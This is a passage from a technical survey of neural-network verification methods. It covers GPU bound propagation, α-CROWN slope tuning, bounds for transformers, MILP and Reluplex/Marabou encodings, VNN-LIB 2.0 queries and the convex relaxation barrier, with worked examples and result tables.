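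Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work well because neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other. Each neuron has its own row in the coefficient matrix, so a single matrix product moves the whole layer's bounds back by one step. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small window of the previous layer. In one of the paper's illustrations, a neuron depends on a 3 × 3 patch one layer back and a 4 × 4 patch two layers back. Most entries of the full matrices are therefore zero, and GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the relevant blocks.

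Standard matrix routines ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. With GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. They used interval arithmetic throughout so that the result holds under any rounding.

Verifiers can also save time by bounding the hidden neurons with a faster method and using the backward pass only for the output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two such hybrids. One uses IBP for the hidden neurons. The other propagates linear bounds forwards, computing a lower and an upper linear function of the input for each neuron from those of the previous layer. Forward propagation avoids a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron, but the computation grows with the number of inputs.

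Forward bounds are also less precise, as a small network with two hidden layers in the same paper illustrates. With slope 0 throughout, the methods give these output ranges:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward linear bounds | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward linear bounds | −42 | 24.3 |

The lower bounds differ because one first-layer neuron affects the output along two paths, with coefficients −3.5 and +2. The backward pass adds these coefficients to get −1.5, then uses one line for the neuron. The forward pass uses an upper line on one path and a lower line on the other, so the two contributions can no longer cancel.

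The time needed to compute hidden bounds also limits how often a verifier can update them. A verifier could compute tighter intervals for every piece after splitting a problem, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tools usually compute these intervals once, at the start, and leave them fixed. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per piece, while evaluating the old linear bounds over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

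### Tuning the slopes

The area rule applies to each neuron in isolation, which can produce a poor bound. Take, for example, the capped network from the previous section, y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), and let v = 2 − y. Since y is at most 3, v has lower limit l = −1. Its upper limit u is 2 if the first layer's lower lines have slope 0, and 4 if they have slope 1. In both cases u is larger than −l, so both CROWN and DeepPoly give the ReLU of v a lower line of slope 1.

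That ReLU has coefficient −1 in y′, so the upper bound on y′ depends on its lower line:

y′ ≤ 2 − αv = 2 − 2α + αy ≤ 2 + α·x1 ≤ 2 + α.

With slope 1 the bound is 3, which is too loose to prove y′ ≤ 2.5, although plain boxes prove it. With slope 0 the bound is 2, the true maximum. Setting every lower slope to 0 makes linear bounds provably at least as tight as IBP, and Xu and colleagues suggest this option for training. But slope 0 is not always best. The expression ReLU(z) − z is never negative, and only slope 1 proves this when z can be positive.

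Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replaced the area rule with optimisation. Later papers call their method α-CROWN. For a lower bound, it looks for

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope in α between 0 and 1,

where L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces. The worst-corner formula solves the inner minimisation directly. The result depends on the slopes through ordinary arithmetic, so the software that computes gradients for training can also compute how the bound changes with each slope. Gradient ascent then moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that leaves the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. For an upper bound the method goes downhill. In the capped network, the derivative of 2 + α is 1, so α falls until it reaches 0. The verifier can stop at any step, because every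 intermediate bound is valid, and in this example it has a proof as soon as α drops below 1/2.

If the hidden bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same result as solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation, since the slopes correspond to variables in the program's dual. α-CROWN can do better because the hidden bounds also depend on the slopes. For example, if the first layer's lower lines have slope 1, the verifier finds v in [−1, 4]. The upper line for the ReLU of v is then 0.8(v + 1), and a linear program with these constraints gives y′ a lower bound of −0.4. Lowering the first layer's slopes to 0 narrows the bounds on v to [−1, 2]. The upper line becomes (2/3)(v + 1), and the lower bound on y′ rises to 0, which is exact. A linear program cannot make this improvement by itself, because treating l and u as variables would make the constraints nonlinear.

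Xu and colleagues observed the same effect on a larger network. The linear program's bound was initially much tighter than the one from untuned slopes, but tuning the slopes by gradient steps soon produced a tighter bound than the linear program's. A second linear program, built from the improved hidden-layer bounds, gave a bound only slightly tighter than the tuned one. They report that their method was one to two orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

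Much of the benefit appears when a verifier has to bound thousands of subproblems. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, a splitting verifier with tuned slopes averaged 82 seconds per property and timed out on 1.6% of them, while the fastest verifier based on linear programming averaged 1,846 seconds and timed out on 18.4%. Part of this difference comes from processing many subproblems at once on a GPU. β-CROWN later extended the optimisation to include the constraints that neuron splits create.

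### Other network structures and activation functions

Early implementations of linear bounds each handled one type of network, and researchers derived the formulas for each new type by hand. auto_LiRPA, a software library by Xu, Shi and colleagues, works on any computation graph, a diagram in which each node is an operation and arrows show which results it uses. Each node stores the coefficients that multiply its value in the bound on the output. If several later nodes use the same value, as with the skip connections of residual networks, the algorithm adds the coefficients from all of them before moving further back. The procedure resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, but needs a linear relaxation at each nonlinear node.

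The library needs rules only for linear maps and for nonlinear functions of one or two variables. It can also treat the network's weights as uncertain inputs. For text, the input region may be the set of sentences made by replacing up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. This set is finite, and the worst-corner formula no longer applies. Xu and colleagues go through the original sentence word by word and record the lowest value of the bound for each number of replacements so far, which finds the worst sentence without listing every possible sentence.

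For a function of one variable, the rule must supply a line above the graph and a line below it. CROWN does this for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, which are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the interval [l, u] contains only positive values, the straight line between the two ends of the graph lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If it contains only negative values, the straight line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which CROWN finds by binary search. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve on the negative side. If the touching point would fall outside the interval, CROWN uses the line between the two ends instead. Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% more computing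 time for these functions than for ReLU.

### Attention and softmax

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder to bound. Their attention layers combine information from all positions in a text by computing

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V,

in the notation of *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). The matrices Q, K and V are all linear functions of the layer's input, and d_k is a fixed number. When the input varies, so do all three matrices, and the layer multiplies them together. In a feedforward network, by contrast, one factor in every product is a fixed weight.

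Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bound a product xy between two planes. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and neither can (x − l_x)(u_y − y). Multiplying these out gives

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The planes can be far from the product. If x and y both range over [−1, 1], the lower plane is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1 it equals −3, while the product is 1.

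Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Shi and colleagues split it into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and relax each nonlinear step separately. The errors from these relaxations accumulate, and relaxing the multiplication by V adds more. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax as a whole. Verification using planes tangent to these bounds certified significantly more test images than verification using the older linear bounds, on small image classifiers with attention. The products outside the softmax still have to be bounded separately.

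Attention also makes the backward pass computationally heavy, because every position depends on every other and the verifier has to keep coefficients for all pairs. Shi and colleagues therefore used forward bounds inside the attention layers and backward bounds elsewhere. On small sentiment classifiers, this took 24 seconds and a fully backward method took 179, and both certified an average radius of 0.439. Forward bounds alone took 13 seconds but certified only 0.366.

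Precision declined quickly as they added layers. In another experiment, they changed the numerical vector that represents one word in a Yelp review and measured how far it could provably move without changing the predicted sentiment. For comparison, they found the nearest real word that did change it. The average distances were:

| Transformer layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
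|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The exact safe distance lies between the last two columns. Since the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changed, the decline in the certified distance probably reflects looser bounds more than weaker networks. Shi and colleagues also simplified the models by removing a division from the normalisation layers. They considered large pretrained models such as BERT too difficult to verify tightly.

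Still, linear bounds can prove useful properties of small transformers that interval bound propagation (IBP) cannot. In the auto_LiRPA experiments, an ordinarily trained sentiment classifier was correct on 82% of test sentences. With up to six synonym substitutions allowed, linear bounds proved its predictions correct and robust for 38.7% of the sentences, compared with 0.6% for IBP. Training against bounds of this kind raised the proven share to 77.4%, while accuracy on unchanged sentences fell only to 78.5%.

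Bounding a complicated function one simple operation at a time also loses precision in control systems, where a network steers a vehicle or robot whose motion follows nonlinear equations. Akinwande and colleagues instead enclose a whole function of several variables between two planes. A verifier can tune the slopes of these planes by gradient steps, as in α-CROWN, and use the planes in ordinary linear bound propagation. It can then bound the network and the motion together over several time steps.

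## Encoding the network exactly for an SMT or integer-programming solver

Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds all fail to prove y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network because they over-approximate its ReLUs. A solver encoding can represent the ReLUs exactly. Two common kinds of general-purpose solver are integer-programming solvers, which come from operations research, and SMT solvers, which come from software verification.

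### One ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A network's weighted sums are already linear. For an unstable ReLU with weighted sum z between l and u and output a, the encoding adds a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

Two inequalities hold in both cases, since max(0, z) is never below 0 or z:

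a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z.

The upper limits depend on the case. An off neuron needs a ≤ 0, and an on neuron needs a ≤ z. Each limit has to disappear in the other case, and adding a large enough term achieves this. The output of an on neuron is at most u, so a ≤ 0 becomes

a ≤ uδ.

For an off neuron, a is 0 and z can be as low as l, so adding −l to the right-hand side of a ≤ z makes it harmless:

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

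With δ = 0, the four inequalities force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. With δ = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0. The encoding therefore allows exactly the ReLU's input-output pairs. It is called the "big-M" encoding because many versions use one large constant M in place of both u and −l.

In the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The full program is to maximise a1 + a2 with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, δ1 and δ2 equal to 0 or 1, and

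a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ x1 + x2, a1 ≤ 2·δ1, a1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − δ1),

a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ x1 − x2, a2 ≤ 2·δ2, a2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − δ2).

A solver first lets δ1 and δ2 take fractional values, which gives a linear program equivalent to the triangle relaxation, with a maximum of 3. The solver then tries both values of δ1. With δ1 = 0 the maximum falls to 2, but with δ1 = 1 it is still 3, so the solver keeps δ1 = 1 and tries both values of δ2, getting 2 each time. After five linear programs it has the true maximum, 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5, and an input that attains it, such as (1, 1).

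Other piecewise-linear operations have similar encodings. For a maximum, each candidate gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The encoding can omit any candidate whose upper bound is below another candidate's lower bound.

### Why set propagation comes first

The tightness of l and u has a large effect on the search. Suppose a user doesn't compute them and writes M = 100 in place of 2. The constraints still describe the network exactly, but the first linear program now gives a maximum of 101. Fixing δ1 lowers this only to 51 in the off case and 52 in the on case. The solver can't discard either case and has to go through all four activation patterns. In a larger network, every neuron whose state isn't yet fixed can loosen the bound in this way.

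Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real behaviour of the network. With u = 0.5 for both neurons, the constraints would limit y to at most 1, and the solver would report the false property y ≤ 1.5 as proved. An exact encoding is therefore sound only if the set propagation that supplies its bounds is sound.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a verifier called MIPVerify around this observation. It bounds every neuron by interval arithmetic first. If the interval shows that the neuron is stable, the neuron needs no δ and the verifier moves on. Only if the neuron still looks unstable does it solve linear programs to tighten l and u. (In the first layer it never does, since interval arithmetic is already exact there.)

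To measure the effect of each choice, Tjeng and colleagues removed one at a time, on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. The figures are averages per image:

| Version | Seconds computing bounds | Seconds searching | Subproblems explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just the region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 |
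| One constant M in place of −l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 |

The third row excludes the hour spent once on computing bounds shared by all images. Those bounds are correct but much too wide for a small region around one image, so the search becomes about 700 times slower. Using the larger of −l and u as M for each neuron, as in the last row, made the whole procedure over a thousand times slower. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, probably because the linear programs for later layers also had to use the looser constraints.

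Tight bounds let Tjeng and colleagues determine exactly, for the first time, how often an attacker could succeed against an MNIST classifier when every pixel may change by up to ε. For the same 4,804-ReLU network, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Projected gradient descent had found counterexamples for 4.11%, and the best earlier proofs had only shown that the share was at most 5.82%. The attack missed many more counterexamples at larger ε. On a network trained for ε = 0.4, it succeeded on 39% of the images, although counterexamples existed for 49%.

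Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. With ε = 8/255, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the images. This rate is low partly because the network misclassified 73% of the unmodified images, which need no proof.

MIPVerify was also about 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the SMT-based verifier of Katz and colleagues, at finding the smallest input change that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. The comparison is rough because the Reluplex times came from another group's paper.

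### Reluplex

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a "theory solver", which checks whether the arithmetic that follows from those choices has a solution. The obvious encoding of a ReLU is a choice: either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z < 0 and a = 0. The solver may then have to try every activation pattern, and Katz and colleagues observed that this happens in practice as well as in theory.

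They instead built the ReLU into the theory solver, starting from the simplex method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. At each step, simplex moves one such variable back to its limit and keeps the equations true by adjusting another variable that has room to move in the required direction. If no variable has room, the constraints have no solution.

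Reluplex also lets a neuron's output a differ temporarily from ReLU(z), where z is the neuron's weighted sum. Once all variables are within their limits, it picks a ReLU where the two still differ and changes either a or z to make them match. This may push other variables outside their limits, in which case simplex runs again.

Consider the false property y ≤ 1.5. To refute it, a solver can look for an input with y ≥ 1.6. Starting with every variable at zero, one possible run is:

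| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.6 |
| Raise y by raising a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | a1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 by raising x2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | x2 is above 1 |
| Lower x2, raise x1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | none |

The input (0.6, 1) is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting either neuron.

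For the true property y ≤ 2.5, such a run can't succeed. The linear constraints alone have solutions with y above 2.5, so simplex never finds them infeasible, but repairing one ReLU always violates another constraint. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits a neuron when its count reaches five. If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and y is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, the solver has to split the second neuron too, and then finds that neither case has a solution.

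Reluplex also tightens the variables' bounds during the search, which can fix a neuron's state without a split. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the states of all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, conflict analysis can undo several splits at once.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple ACAS Xu queries that all had solutions, with a four-hour limit for each query. Two of the four SMT solvers solved no queries, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, solved three within about a second and timed out on every query that required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. In the later MIPVerify results, integer programming outperformed Reluplex. The networks and regions differed, but the experiment with the constant M suggests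 that tight bounds explain much of the reversal.

On the ten full properties, Reluplex took anywhere from minutes to days:

| Property | Result | Total hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | counterexamples for 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3 | proved for 42 networks | 8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 | 23,940 |
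| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | proved, one network each | 89 | 922,932 |
| 7 | timeout, one network | – | – |
| 8 | counterexample, one network | 11 | 116,697 |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They considered the violations of property 2 acceptable.

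These proofs use floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 simplex steps, Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and, if the error exceeds one millionth, rebuilds its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure, which repairs ReLUs one at a time. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that by default uses a different procedure, DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU outputs are from their correct values and tries to reduce this total to zero while staying within a relaxation of the constraints. In the two-neuron network, for example, the triangle relaxation allows a2 = 1 at the corner (1, 1), where the correct output is 0,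 so the violation there is 1. If the total reaches zero, the solver has found a real input and output of the network. Otherwise it splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

Marabou 2.0 also runs set propagation throughout the search. After each split, it uses the latest limits to compute linear bounds of the DeepPoly or CROWN kind and passes them to the solver. To make splits simpler, the tool adds a variable for the difference a − z, which is never negative. Setting this variable's upper limit to zero switches a neuron on, and setting the upper limit of a to zero switches it off. Simplex needs no new equations for this, which cut its running time by more than half. In another mode, Marabou does the initial bounding and then passes a big-M encoding to Gurobi, because the two solvers tend to do well on different problems.

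Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Each problem had one processor core and a time limit of one hour. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

Marabou can also produce a proof that another program can check. To show that a query has no counterexample, Marabou records its tree of splits and a list of weights for each final case. The sum of the constraints, multiplied by these weights, is an inequality that the variables' limits contradict. In the two-neuron network with both neurons on, the equations add up to y = 2·x1, so y can't exceed 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. For ACAS Xu, Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 problems, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total.

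These proofs can become very large because their size depends on the number of splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports making them about ten times smaller by removing unnecessary steps. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built *PICID* by combining Marabou with CaDiCaL, a widely used Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver. PICID learns from failed cases and writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. More than 99% of its proofs passed the check. PICID gave one wrong answer in the evaluation, and the proof for that answer showed which steps may have caused the error. The proofs still don't cover Marabou's initial simplification of the problem.

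Other additions are meant to make Marabou faster. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute constraints that involve several neurons at once, but only for a few selected neurons. With these constraints, Marabou solved 49% more problems on MNIST networks. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) changes how Marabou chooses the first five levels of splits, and *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) derives rules about how the states of different neurons depend on each other.

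### Properties that constraints can express

An exact encoding also lets the solver find either a proof or a counterexample in the same search. If the solver finds values for all the variables, the values of x1 and x2 are a counterexample. A propagated bound of 3 doesn't provide such an input, so the verifier has to look for one separately.

Users can also combine conditions freely with "and" and "or", and can include any variable in the encoding. For example, a user can require a hidden neuron to be on by setting the lower limit of its weighted sum to zero. Researchers have used Marabou this way to prove that certain activation patterns always lead to the same prediction.

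A query can contain several networks or several copies of one. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, could receive very different scores. The query has twice as many ReLUs and does not limit the inputs to a small region, and they could rule this out only for small networks. Wu and colleagues describe a query with one copy of a robot's controller for each time step. Extra constraints link each step to the next and require the last state to equal the first, so a solution is a loop in which the robot would be stuck forever. Marabou found such loops where gradient-based searches found none, and some of them later occurred on a real robot.

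Until recently, the common query language couldn't express such properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB 1.0 could refer to only one network, so people merged several networks into a single file before verifying them. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that a solver can't identify which parts are copies and so can't reuse its bounds for them. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark also needed a workaround, because its properties compare the output with a linear function of the input. It uses a network altered to pass the input through to the output.

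VNN-LIB 2.0, which came out in 2026, removes these limits. The following query asks whether the output of the two-neuron network can ever fall when x1 rises and x2 stays the same (it omits the opening line with the version number):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
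(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= U[0] 1.0) (<= X[0] U[0])))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The correct answer is "unsat", because neither z1 nor z2 falls when x1 rises. The "equal-to" line means that g is the same network as f. For two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, the user writes "isomorphic-to" instead. Other declarations name hidden values or multiple inputs and outputs.

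A query normally states the network's number format, such as 32-bit floating point, so a solver that ignores rounding answers a different question from the one in the query. By writing "real", the user explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding and treat the network as a function of exact real numbers.

According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Four benchmarks in the extended track exist only in that format, including one that checks whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic and one that compares ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. Methods other than solver encodings can also handle such properties. For example, PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, supports queries with several networks.

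### Why large image networks are out of reach

The number of unstable neurons affects the solving time far more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues give these averages for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
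| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The second and third networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on attacks took the solver almost 40 times as long. The smallest network took the longest, and its average time would have been higher without the 20-minute limit, because the solver left about 16% of the images undecided.

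Training for provable robustness keeps more than 99% of the first network's neurons stable, and without it the solver would probably have failed. An ordinary image network isn't trained this way, so thousands of its neurons can be unstable, and each of those needs its own yes-or-no variable.

Each step also becomes slow, because every subproblem is a linear program with variables for the neurons of the whole network, and simplex solves it one pivot at a time. Linear bound propagation instead computes bounds with a few large matrix products on a GPU. These bounds may be somewhat looser, but a verifier can process many more subproblems in the same time.

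Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023 and was the best tool that ran without a GPU. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that it entered 11 benchmarks in 2024. It is not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, still uses the big-M encoding, but only for smaller networks and after tightening l and u with α-CROWN.

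## Convex relaxations and the precision they can reach

Letting each yes-or-no variable δ in the exact encoding take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program (LP). For the two-neuron network, the LP gives a bound of 3, the same as linear bound propagation.

### The triangle relaxation

The big-M encoding gives each unstable neuron two upper limits, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Once δ can be fractional, it is possible to eliminate it. Multiply the first inequality by −l and the second by u, both of which are positive, and add them. The terms with δ cancel, leaving (u − l)a ≤ u(z − l), or

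a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the top edge of the triangle that relaxed star sets also use. The other two edges are a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Eliminating δ does not loosen the relaxation, because every point in the triangle has some δ between 0 and 1 that satisfies both original limits. The triangle is also commonly called the Planet relaxation, as in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

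In the two-neuron network, the LP reaches its maximum of 3 at, for example, the corner (1, 1) with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1. The second neuron's real output there is 0, but the LP allows a2 = 1 by setting δ2 to 1/2, halfway between off and on.

### Why propagation and linear programming agree

One can bound an LP's maximum without solving it by multiplying each constraint by a non-negative weight and adding the results, with the weights chosen so that the sum gives an upper limit on the objective. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the lowest limit. In the example, weight 1 on both top edges and on x1 ≤ 1 gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, as the backward pass does. The LP has a point with value 3, so no other weights can give a lower limit.

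In a deeper network, the backward pass sets the weights layer by layer. If a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, that coefficient becomes the weight on the triangle's top edge. If the coefficient is negative, the pass splits its absolute value between the two lower edges, with a share α for a ≥ z and 1 − α for a ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities in these proportions gives a ≥ αz, the lower line of linear bound propagation. Choosing the slope α therefore means choosing dual weights, and every choice gives a valid bound. The upper bound in the example uses no lower edges, so there is no α to choose and propagation reaches the LP's optimum directly.

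*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) used the dual to bound every output that a perturbed input can produce, and verified much larger networks than earlier work had. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) later showed that several methods use the same backward pass with different slopes α. The pass is Wong and Kolter's algorithm when the slopes are arbitrary, Fast-Lin when α = u/(u − l), and CROWN when α is chosen separately for each neuron.

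The dual also has a practical advantage over the original LP, because any valid weights give a safe bound, even if the search stops early and the bound is loose. Stopping early on the original LP may not give a safe bound. For example, the point x1 = x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1 satisfies every constraint and has value 2, but other points reach 3.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues argued that all of these methods share a limit. The argument has five steps:

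1. Each method encloses the pairs (z, a) that a neuron can produce in a convex set, over an interval [l, u], and treats each neuron separately.
2. The smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph over [l, u] is the triangle.
3. For given intervals, the LP with a triangle for every unstable neuron is therefore at least as tight as any other method of this kind.
4. The intervals come from the same methods applied to earlier layers. Solving two such LPs for every neuron, layer by layer, gives the tightest intervals.
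5. Duality offers no way out. Under mild conditions, the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the LP. The dual of the original problem, with exact ReLUs, looks stronger but also gives the same bound.

This limit applies to interval bounds, DeepZ, CROWN and α-CROWN. For the two-neuron network the limit is 3, because the point (a1, a2) = (2, 1) lies inside both neurons' triangles and no method that relaxes the neurons separately can exclude it.

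The argument doesn't show how far the limit is from the truth. To measure this, Salman and colleagues solved the LPs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's fast dual algorithm, projected gradient descent, and MIPVerify's integer programs, each limited to an hour. The figures below are shares of the test images for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with misclassified images counted as counterexamples.

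| Training | ε | Counterexample found | Unproved by MILP | Unproved by best LP | Unproved by fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacks, solving all the LPs exactly proved robustness for about 10% more of the images than the fast algorithm. The LPs still missed at least another 27% that the MILP solver proved robust. This gap is small only in the last row, where training had already adapted the network to this relaxation.

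In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues used ten images from each data set and searched for the largest ε they could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest ε at which attacks succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, so the table is better evidence for the barrier than this experiment is.

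In 2019 these results were a strong reason to stop refining single-neuron bounds. They do not limit convex relaxations in general, because the argument starts from an assumption that a method can drop.

### Constraints on several neurons or several inputs

In the two-neuron network, the sums satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.

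Adding a1 + a2 ≤ 2 to the LP lowers its maximum from 3 to 2, which is exact.

In 2019 Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, the first method to compute such constraints systematically. It takes a group of up to k unstable neurons and a polytope that contains their joint inputs. The goal is to find the convex hull of all the input-output pairs, the smallest convex set that contains them. The group has up to 2^k on-off combinations, and within each the ReLUs are linear. In the example, the new constraint is the long edge of the output triangle that exact star sets also produce.

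The gain depends on having constraints that relate the inputs. If the only constraints were that z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], the convex hull would be the product of the two separate triangles, and the LP's maximum would stay at 3. The computation also grows quickly with group size, which restricts the method to small groups.

It is also possible to pass the barrier one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum, but a verifier can relate the output to each input of that sum individually. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest relaxation of this kind when the inputs lie in a box. For the two neurons it includes

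a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2,

which hold because x1 is at most 1 and neither right-hand side is negative. Their sum is a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so this relaxation is exact here as well. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but an algorithm can quickly find the one that the current solution violates most and add only that. A fast propagation method built on these inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method below the barrier.

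Marabou's recent extension by Shmuel and Katz computes joint constraints for only two or three neurons in one layer. It scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much that neuron loosens the output bound, then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the largest total score. Each constraint gives every chosen neuron a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two non-zero. This allows 4 sets of coefficients for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, not counting the choice of slopes. To tighten a constraint, the tool bounds it separately for each combination of the chosen neurons' on-off states and keeps the weakest of these bounds.

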